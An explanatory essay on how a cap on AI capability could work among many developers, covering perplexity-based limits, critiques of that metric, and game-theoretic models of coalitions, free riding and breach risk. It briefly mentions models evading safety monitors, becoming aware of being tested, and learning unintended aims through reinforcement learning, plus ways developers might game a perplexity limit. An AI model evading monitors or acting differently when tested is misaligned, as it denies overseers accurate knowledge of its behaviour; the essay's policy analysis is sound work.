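# Capping AI capability with many developers: free riders, holdouts and open-weight models

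## What a capability cap is and whom it would have to bind

A capability cap is an agreement among AI developers, or among the states that govern them, not to build systems above a stated level. The level may be a measure of ability, such as a score on a set of tests, or a proxy that usually rises with ability, such as the amount of computation used in training. Signatories are those who accept the cap. An outsider is a developer the cap does not bind, and a holdout is an outsider who could join but declines. A real cap would have to work among many parties, and an arrangement that holds between two developers may fail among twenty. Arguments about such agreements nevertheless often start from just two parties, either rival companies or the United States and China.

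A cap differs from a pause, a speed limit and a safety standard, none of which sets a maximum level of capability. A pause halts work for a period, whatever level the developer has reached. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted a limited pause in late November 2026, when it delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by six weeks. A speed limit slows progress. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, but a company under that rule could still reach any level later. A safety standard governs how developers work, not how capable their models may become. Six technology firms signed a voluntary accord of this kind at the White House in September 2026, covering internal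 controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

### Yardsticks for a ceiling

The main advantage of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a measure is that a developer knows it before the run begins. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that American, European, British and Chinese rules for frontier AI largely assume that more pretraining is how systems become more capable. By then, companies were getting much of their improvement by letting models reason for longer before answering. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's figures for 2026 instead show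 pretraining speeding up, but the warning about gains from other sources still holds.

A fixed compute ceiling also loosens over time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data increased what a given compute budget could achieve by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, far below commercial scale, so the exact factors may not carry over. The effect is still visible at the frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, according to a company disclosure described in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), so a ceiling at 10^26 would have allowed most of them.

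Test scores come closer to what a cap is meant to limit, but a developer can obtain them only once the model exists. Tests also become less informative as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

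Prediction error, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of a text it has not seen. Developers can track it during training, and unlike a test, it does not stop being useful once models can answer all the questions.

Whichever measure they choose, the parties must also decide how high to set the cap. Some proposals set it at human level, where people can still check a system's work. Systems that learn only by imitating human reasoning tend to stay near that level because they have no better examples to copy. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whatever succeeds, has no such limit.

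### Pachocki's common limits

The most discussed recent proposal for a cap uses prediction error. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, the predictor's quality is a fair guide to general ability, and companies could use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

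The measure is log-perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages:

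log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, one that always gave it one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would score 2.30. Raising e to the power of the score gives the perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

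OpenAI measured the loss, or prediction error, of 13 of its models on unpublished text from its own codebase, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from choosing among 2.7 equally likely options to choosing among 2.1. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

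Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options at each token. At the pace since February, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier pace. Anyone who wants a limit in or above that range therefore has little time to negotiate one.

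*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They would then move on to the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written-out reasoning for signs of bad intent. He expects such checks to become less reliable as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. The proposal is closer to a series of caps, each with its own condition for going further, than to the "speed limit" described in some coverage.

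As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki gives neither a level for the first limit nor a starting date. He also doesn't say who would judge whether a company has complied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the company's most important publication in a while. Several OpenAI employees replied to critics that it was not yet a specific proposal.

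### Objections to the metric

Companies do not measure on the same scale because their tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens, differ. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 90 units. If its developer's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the average error is 0.90. If another developer's tokenizer cuts it into 120, an equally good model scores 0.75. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model that did the new mathematics. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much nearer to any fixed limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the possibility that even OpenAI's own series has this problem, because the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

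This can be fixed by dividing by characters instead of tokens and by using a shared test set, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build fairly easily. But someone has to apply the fixes for every signatory, and each signatory has a reason to argue for the version that favors it.

Gains made after pretraining are harder to deal with. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss on its own makes a poor limit, because it does not register reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. His main evidence consists of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities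 Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. OpenAI's chart supports this conclusion over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages.

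Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a perplexity cap would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each model's pretrained version, corrected for tokenizers, and fitted capability scores to perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best models in the group (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On these figures, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would move money and staff into the stages it doesn't restrict, and the historical data don't reflect that shift.

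Kaplan thinks this shift would itself do harm, because reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching a model aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply.

A company could also cheat with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity, which is calculated from the logarithms of these probabilities, would be infinite even if the model were extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues, who use this example, expect auditors to catch anything so crude. They worry more about subtler methods, such as using an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next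 token, where it may be unclear whether anyone has cheated. They also describe a problem they call overhang. A cap on finished models does not stop research into better ways of training them, so unused discoveries accumulate, and a company that leaves the agreement, or anyone who steals the discoveries, can advance quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, draws the same concern from Anthropic's reply.

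None of these critics wants to drop limits. Larsen and colleagues would accept even the simple version, with a reasonable third party as judge, though they prefer other schemes. Kaplan would track three things besides loss: ability after all training is complete, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports on how much AI is speeding up AI research, along with the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Kaplan's design looks better, but it costs more with every developer it covers. Two companies can agree to admit each other's auditors, but a volunteer project has no company for auditors to work inside, and a company in a hostile state may refuse to admit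 them.

### The dilemma with two developers

Even if capability could be measured perfectly, a developer would need a reason to stay under the cap. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each keep the cap or break it. If either one keeps it, the world becomes safer, which is worth 2 to each developer, but the one that keeps it loses 3 in sales and competitive position. The numbers are only illustrative. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

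| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A breaks the cap | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. If B breaks the cap, A gets −1 by keeping it and 0 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the cap in both cases, and so does B, so both break it and get 0 each when they could have had 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. A company that followed this advice would keep the cap in both columns of the table and accept the risk of −1.

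Two developers, A and B, can sustain a cap if they face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. A can promise to keep the cap only as long as B does. Breaking it then gains B one point now but loses B one point in every later round, so B does not come out ahead if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if there is a next round, and a developer that expects one breach to give it a decisive lead has little to fear from retaliation.

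The payoffs may also be wrong. Suppose that a single dangerous system anywhere is enough to hurt everyone, so that the safety benefit, now worth 4 to each developer, arrives only if both keep the cap. A developer that breaks the cap while its rival keeps it then gets 0 instead of 1, so neither wants to break it first. Each still has to trust the other, because a developer that keeps the cap alone gets −3. Much of the disagreement over caps comes from developers' different beliefs about which table describes their situation. Those who think the next model will probably be safe and profitable believe it is the first, while those who think the model could be a catastrophe for its own makers believe it is something like the second.

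### Who the other developers are

Even a short list of leading American companies has more than two names. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the September White House meeting. Nvidia mainly sells chips, which leaves five whose main interest in a cap is as developers. Those five make ten pairs of rivals, and the companies in each pair have their own suspicions of each other.

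American laws and White House accords do not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many of these companies, like Mistral in France and a number of others, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A publisher cannot recall such a model once others have copies. Anyone with suitable hardware can measure its perplexity, as Ivanov did, but a model found to be above the ceiling would already be in circulation.

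Smaller companies rarely pretrain large models. They train open-weight models further for their own purposes, so a limit on pretraining loss would barely affect them, even though the gains in Kaplan's table come from this later kind of training. Volunteer groups are even harder to bring under a cap. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online chat group, trained and released language models with donated computing power. A group like that may have no legal address and no officer who could sign an agreement on its behalf.

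Only a state can compel the companies on its territory to obey a cap, so states have to sign any binding agreement. But a state's armed forces and intelligence services may also want systems above the cap, and the state can build them in secret or shelter a company that does.

With this many developers, the two-by-two table is no longer much use, and three questions replace it. The first is who joins, since a developer that expects the others to restrain themselves anyway can benefit from the safety without restraining itself. The second is who breaks the cap, since each further developer is another that might do so through ambition, carelessness or a different view of the danger. The third is who catches up, since signatories stop at the cap while outsiders keep advancing towards it, and the time outsiders take to reach it limits how long the signatories can wait.

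## Free riding: how many developers will restrain themselves

When a developer holds back a dangerous model, everyone is safer, including rivals that held back nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Only the developer loses sales and competitive position, and a rival that enjoys the safety without restraining itself is a free rider. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic account. In a large group, each member receives only a small part of the benefit its contribution creates, so it contributes too little or nothing, even if all of them would gain by contributing. Small groups do better, especially if one member gains so much that it would provide the good by itself.

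*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, argues that a company that pauses alone may give up years of work and its place among the leaders without making anyone safer. A cap therefore needs enough participating companies to make their sacrifice worthwhile.

### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling worked out how large a group must be for its members to benefit from restraint when nobody else joins them. He began with professional hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so anyway, "because the other guys don't". He then extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of people facing the same either-or choice. As in the two-player version, each person does better by refusing restraint, and each is better off the more the others restrain themselves.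 Schelling's k is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. Members of a smaller group would lose by restraint, and even when a group reaches k, the free riders outside it gain more than its members do.

The number of outsiders affects k differently in different problems. If shipowners want a lighthouse, k of them can split the bill and profit, however many others use it without paying. But if enough boats hunt whales without limit, the whales will disappear even if other boats hold back, so no number of whalers can gain by restraining themselves.

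AI resembles the lighthouse if each developer's risky training adds to the danger, so that any developer that stops reduces it. It resembles whaling if outsiders take over the customers, staff and chips that signatories give up and soon build the same systems. *Who Can Say No?* claims that a lone pause makes nobody safer, which would make AI like whaling. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing companies and finds that a lone pause would help. When one company cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring. Because the 75% is an assumption, the 27% matters more than the absolute probabilities.

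### Ten developers

An example with ten identical developers follows the lighthouse pattern. Each developer either keeps the cap or ignores it. A developer that keeps it loses 7 and makes the world safer, which is worth 2 to each of the ten, itself included. If m developers keep the cap, each of them gets 2m − 7, and each of the others gets 2m.

| Developers keeping the cap | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
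|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 10 | 13 | – |

A developer that restrains itself alone loses 5. If three restrain themselves, they still lose 1 each, but four gain 1 each, so k is 4. All ten together would gain 13 each.

If each developer decides separately and takes the others' choices as given, none keeps the cap, because keeping it always means giving up 7 to gain only 2. Four developers can do better by agreeing to restrain themselves only as long as the group gains from it. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop too, and the one that left gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by staying.

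A fifth developer has no such reason to stay. As a member it would get 3, but if it leaves, the other four still gain from restraining themselves and keep doing so, and it gets 8. The coalition therefore stays at four. Its members get 1 each and the six outsiders get 8 each, for a total of 52, compared with 130 if everyone had joined. Every developer would rather be one of the six, and nothing in the example determines which four have to sign. The example does not yet include treaty clauses, which can enlarge the coalition by making more members indispensable, or penalties, which can enlarge it by reducing what outsiders get.

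An agreement like the one among the four is self-enforcing because each member prefers to keep it, given what the others do, even though no one can compel them to. A coalition of signatories is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

This test comes from research on price-fixing. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at the higher price. The firms outside always earn more. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, whose promoters could expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". Write M(k) for what a member of a coalition of k gets, and O(k) for what an outsider gets. Stability then has two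 parts:

- Internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- External stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

In the ten-developer example, a group of four passes both parts of the test. If a member left, its payoff would fall from M(4) = 1 to O(3) = 0, because the remaining three would give up. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from O(4) = 8 to M(5) = 3.

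d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel, because one firm's exit lowers the price enough to hurt the firm that leaves. With infinitely many tiny firms no cartel is stable, since no single exit has a noticeable effect. They also worked through a case with simple demand and cost curves. Whenever the industry had at least four firms, the only stable cartel had three members.

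### Why the number is often three

Economists got the same number when they applied the test to pollution treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1991; journal version 1993), found that only a few countries would cooperate. Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. In the standard version of the argument, each party chooses how much to cooperate, not just whether to.

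Suppose N identical developers each choose an amount of restraint, q. Each unit of restraint by any developer is worth b to every developer. A developer loses cq²/2 by restraining itself by q, so each further unit adds a larger loss than the one before. A developer acting alone restrains itself until the loss from another unit would exceed b, which happens at q = b/c. A coalition of k developers counts the benefit to all its members, so each member chooses k times as much restraint, q = kb/c.

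Total restraint is then (b/c) × (k² + N − k), and every developer receives b times that amount. Subtracting costs and measuring everything in units of b²/c gives:

member of a coalition of k: k²/2 + N − k

outsider: k² + N − k − 1/2

If a member leaves and the remaining k − 1 adjust their restraint to suit the smaller group, the leaver saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. Total restraint falls by 2(k − 1), so the leaver loses that much in benefits. Since k² − 1 equals (k − 1)(k + 1), leaving is worthwhile when (k + 1)/2 is greater than 2, or when k is greater than 3. At k = 3, the gain and the loss are equal. The result doesn't depend on N, so the limit is three members whether there are ten developers or a thousand.

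With ten developers, each would get 9.5 without an agreement and 50 if all ten cooperated. In a coalition of three, each member would get 11.5, the same as it would get by leaving. A fourth developer would get 14 by joining but 15.5 by staying out. The coalition of three would achieve about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With a hundred developers, it would achieve about 0.12%.

The exact limit depends on the payoffs. If costs rise with the cube of restraint instead of the square, the same calculation gives a limit of two. In the either-or example the limit was four, because 4 is the first whole number above 7 divided by 2.

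The order of moves doesn't matter with the linear benefits used here, because an outsider chooses b/c whatever the coalition does. It can matter if each further unit of safety is worth less than the last, because outsiders then choose less safety when signatories choose more, and signatories that move first can take this into account. In Barrett's 1994 model, where signatories move first, a stable coalition can be large, but only when cooperation adds little. Later work narrowed the range of stable coalition sizes. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this literature and reports a typical size of two or three. It also cites a 2006 proof by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that no more than four countries join when benefits and damages are quadratic.

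Three is therefore a poor forecast of how many AI developers would sign. The more dependable result is that, as the group grows, the temptation to leave increases faster than the harm a member does itself by leaving.

### Large coalitions and small gains

Barrett's finding about large coalitions also holds in the either-or example. The table below keeps the cost of restraint at 7 and varies the benefit each of the ten developers gets from one developer's restraint.

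| Value of one developer's restraint to each | Size of the stable coalition | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each if all ten join | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 43 | 20% |

Fewer developers join the agreement as restraint becomes more valuable. If the benefits of restraint barely exceed what developers give up, nine of the ten must act together to gain anything, so all nine are needed and none leaves. If restraint is very valuable, two developers gain even when only they restrain themselves, and the other eight can rely on them. Later theorists named this result after Barrett, and *Barrett's paradox of cooperation in the case of quasi-linear utilities* examines it for a wider class of preferences.

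In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) analysed a repeated prisoners' dilemma among many countries. He found that for some problems even three countries are too many for full cooperation, while for others 200 can manage it. However, a treaty among all 200 or so countries is self-enforcing only if they gain little from it. He also concluded that what limits cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free riders, which is harder than making members comply.

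Climate treaties fit this pattern. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) pointed out that almost every country signed the 1992 climate convention, which set no specific obligations, but only 38 states accepted emission ceilings at Kyoto in 1997. The six signatories of the White House accord accepted no limit on speed and no penalties, and in Gan's model the race goes on as fast as before. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a cap is restraining anyone.

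### The level of the ceiling

A ceiling gives developers an all-or-nothing choice, since a model is either above it or not. A cap is therefore closer to the ten-developer example than to the version with quadratic costs. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls binary choices an analytical convenience for pollution, which a country can cut by any percentage, but accepts that the decision to join a treaty is close to binary.

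The parties can still negotiate how strict the ceiling is, and a looser one may achieve more. Suppose that, in the version with quadratic costs, a coalition asks its members for only half the restraint that would be best for them jointly. With ten developers, the stable size rises from three to six. Each of the six gets 17.5 and would get 17 by leaving, while a seventh would get slightly less by joining than by staying out. Members get 6 points more than members did under the stricter agreement among three, and outsiders get 6 points more than outsiders did. The share of the possible gain achieved doubles, from 12% to 24%. Grabisch and colleagues list modest targets among the ways economists have studied to enlarge agreements.

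Loosening a limit to attract more signatories works for pollution because every ton avoided does some good. AI may pose little risk until it reaches a dangerous level of capability. If so, a ceiling set above that level would provide almost no safety, however many signed.

### Unequal developers

Real developers differ in how much danger their work creates and in how much they would lose by stopping. Suppose three leading companies have the most dangerous models, so each one's restraint is worth 5 to every developer, while the company that restrains itself still loses 7. If two of them restrain themselves, each gains 3 overall, and the third gets 10 by staying out but only 8 by joining. But leaders probably also have more to lose. If restraint means a loss of 16 for each of them, each ends up 1 worse off even when all three take part, so a leaders' agreement never starts.

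Finus reports how inequality affects cooperation in a climate model that uses estimated costs and benefits for twelve world regions. Full cooperation would have raised the net gains from cutting emissions over a century from $1,960 billion to $6,031 billion. But no coalition was stable when any region could join a single agreement and members made no payments to each other. China could cut emissions cheaply and would have made much of the reduction, but it had little to gain. The European Union was in the reverse position. When members divided the surplus in proportion to their emissions, a coalition of the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters became stable and achieved 36% of the possible improvement. Formulas that favored poorer regions on grounds of fairness produced smaller or weaker coalitions.

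Theoretical results are mixed on whether differences between members help large coalitions form. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which concerns space debris, cites work by Barrett and McGinty in which differences in costs and benefits allow larger and more useful coalitions. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that large coalitions of unequal countries form only if they include members with little to contribute. Side payments explain much of the difference between these results, because they let those who gain most pay those who can act at the lowest cost. Carraro and Siniscalco also found that payments could bring in more countries, or even all of them, but the 1993 version adds that this requires some form of commitment. Without it, a developer could accept compensation for staying under a cap and then leave.

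One payoff model may not fit everyone who builds AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI development as a many-player choice between restraint and advance, and counts companies, universities, states and open-source communities among the players. It also acknowledges that grouping them this way does not show that the same model fits them all. A university group that could never reach the ceiling neither loses anything nor improves safety by signing, so we can infer little from its signature about whether the leading developers will join.

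### Restraint for a developer's own sake

The example assumes that a developer gets no more from its own restraint than anyone else does. Some developers may think they get more, because a system that escapes control could ruin its maker first. Suppose three of the ten believe this and value their own restraint at 8 instead of 2. Each of them gains 1 by keeping the cap whatever the others do, so they need no agreement. The other seven face the same choice as before, and four of them can still form a coalition, which brings the number under the cap to seven.

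Two recent models examine when danger alone is enough to make developers restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without government enforcement. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

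*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider losing control bad enough compared with losing the race, each pauses even when the other does not. But for some values in the model, only the leading state pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe more than it fears its rival. The state behind races because it sees its one chance to overtake. This is discouraging for a cap among leaders, since their caution can tempt the next developer to go faster.

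Both models have only two players. Gan's model shows that adding more weakens the motive for restraint, because each of N equal companies counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds for all of them. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, before a company accepts the delay. The threshold is 0.25% under a common rule and 8.3% for each of three racing companies. Of that 8.3%, impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 points, ignoring the danger to the other two companies for 0.5, and the contest for commercial leadership for the remaining 7.5.

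The figure for the contest is large partly because Gan chose the contest's strength so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumed. The contest explains 65% of the difference in the chance of catastrophe between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Even so, much of the 7 that a developer loses by restraining itself in the ten-developer example is probably ground lost to rivals. That part of the loss shrinks as rivals sign, since companies that all slow down keep their relative positions. At the same time, the reward for being the last one outside grows, as it does for a whaler when everyone else stops hunting.

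### What members expect after an exit

The analysis so far assumes that when a member leaves, the others continue if they still gain by doing so. Suppose instead that any exit ends the agreement for good. With ten members, each developer then gets 13 by staying and 0 by leaving, so all ten stay. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, compared the two positions as the thesis of small stable coalitions and the thesis of a grand stable coalition. Much of the disagreement is about what the remaining members would do after an exit.

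In the example, a threat to abandon the cap after one member leaves is hard to believe, because the nine remaining members would get 11 each by keeping it and 0 by giving it up. Altman's advice that no company should let its safety depend on its rivals weakens such threats further. If three members of the coalition of four will keep the cap whatever happens, the fourth gets 6 by leaving and 1 by staying. Unconditional restraint directly makes the world safer, but it also removes the penalty for free riding.

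Between those extremes, a member might expect its exit to set off others. Economists call this farsightedness, an idea Grabisch and colleagues credit to Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis. In the ten-developer example, farsightedness doubles the coalition to eight members, who get 9 each. If one left, the remaining seven would get only 7 each, and more would leave until four remained. The first to leave would then get 8, which is less than the 9 it gets by staying. A group of nine or ten is too large to last, because a departing member can expect the remaining eight to stay together, which would give it 16.

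Separate agreements can have a similar effect. If four developers sign one agreement and four others sign another, each of the eight gets 9. If one member leaves, the remaining three in its group are better off abandoning their agreement too, and the one that left ends up with 8. A single agreement among the same eight would fail without farsighted members, because the other seven would carry on if one left, and the one that left would get 14. An American agreement and a Chinese one might therefore hold where a joint one would not. In Finus's twelve-region model, allowing several agreements also gave better results than allowing only one, provided that existing members could refuse newcomers. The results were still far below full cooperation.

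All these calculations assume that members notice an exit soon enough to respond. But a company can secretly train a stronger model while publicly remaining a member. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see a firm's capabilities only after a delay, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

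## How each added developer changes the chance that the cap is broken

In the ten-developer example, each developer's compliance adds equally to safety, so a cap that nine of them keep provides nine tenths of the benefit. But if a single system above the cap is enough to cause a disaster, nine careful developers and one careless one are no safer than ten careless ones. Economists call this kind of safety a weakest-link good because the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is, just as the lowest stretch of a dike determines whether the land behind it floods.

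Outsiders matter far more when safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that one system above the ceiling is enough to eliminate it. If one developer crosses, the other nine have each lost 7 for nothing. When each system above the ceiling only adds some risk, the first developer to cross reduces the others' safety by a tenth, and the remaining safety may still be worth what they gave up. Which case applies to AI depends on the danger. Losing control of a system that nobody can shut down would be a weakest-link disaster, while the harm from fraud or hacking grows with the number of capable systems in use.

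As in the two-developer version of this case, nobody gains by being the first to break the cap. A developer that leaves a group of ten gets 0 instead of 13, so it cannot free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As theory predicts, they found the least free riding when the smallest contribution set the group's level, and the most when only the largest one counted.

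The difficulty is again trust, and it grows with the number of developers. A developer that keeps the cap loses 7 for certain and gets safety worth 20 only if the other nine keep it too. Keeping the cap is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 35% chance that all nine will, which means being 89% sure of each one. With the same payoffs, a developer would need to be 70% sure of each of the others if there were four developers in total, and 98% sure if there were fifty. In laboratory experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also falls as groups grow, even when the experimenters hold the main payoffs constant, because players become less sure what the others will do.

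### The chance of a first breach

Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of breaking the cap in a given year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that none does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a p of 2% only as an illustration. Its last column assumes that each developer's breach has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster. If a breach always causes a disaster, the chance of disaster equals the chance of at least one breach.

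| Developers | Chance of a breach within a year | Average wait for the first breach | Chance of disaster if each breach carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 13 years | 0.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 years | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 3 years | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 years | 10% |

Fifty developers whose breaches each have a 10% chance of being fatal are about as dangerous as five whose breaches are always fatal. For a given p, the chance of a breach depends on the number of developers multiplied by the number of years, so twenty developers under a two-year cap and four under a ten-year cap both have about a 55% chance of producing one. To keep the yearly chance of a breach at 5%, p could be 1.3% for each of four developers, but only 0.26% for each of twenty.

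Developers differ in reliability. Suppose nineteen have a 1% chance of breaking the cap and one has a 20% chance. The average is still about 2%, and the chance that at least one breaks the cap is 34%. Halving the risk at all nineteen reliable developers lowers this to 27%, while removing the unreliable one lowers it to 17%. The number of developers is therefore a rough guide to the overall risk at best. A twenty-first developer with strict controls adds little risk, but one that never accepted the cap may add more than all the signatories combined.

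### Developers that fail together

Developers read the same research, hire from the same pool of engineers and buy chips from the same few companies, so their decisions are not fully independent. In an extreme case, twenty developers share all their beliefs about the danger, and in one year out of fifty a new result convinces them that breaking the cap is safe. Each developer then has a 2% chance of breaking the cap in a given year, and the chance that at least one does is also 2%, rather than the 33% it would be if they decided independently, but all twenty break it at once. If about half of each developer's 2% comes from shared causes and half from its own circumstances, the yearly chance of a breach is 19%.

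If one breach is enough for disaster, it is better for developers to fail at the same time, since twenty breaches in one year do no more harm than one. Where each breach adds risk, failing together changes the timing of breaches but not their average number.

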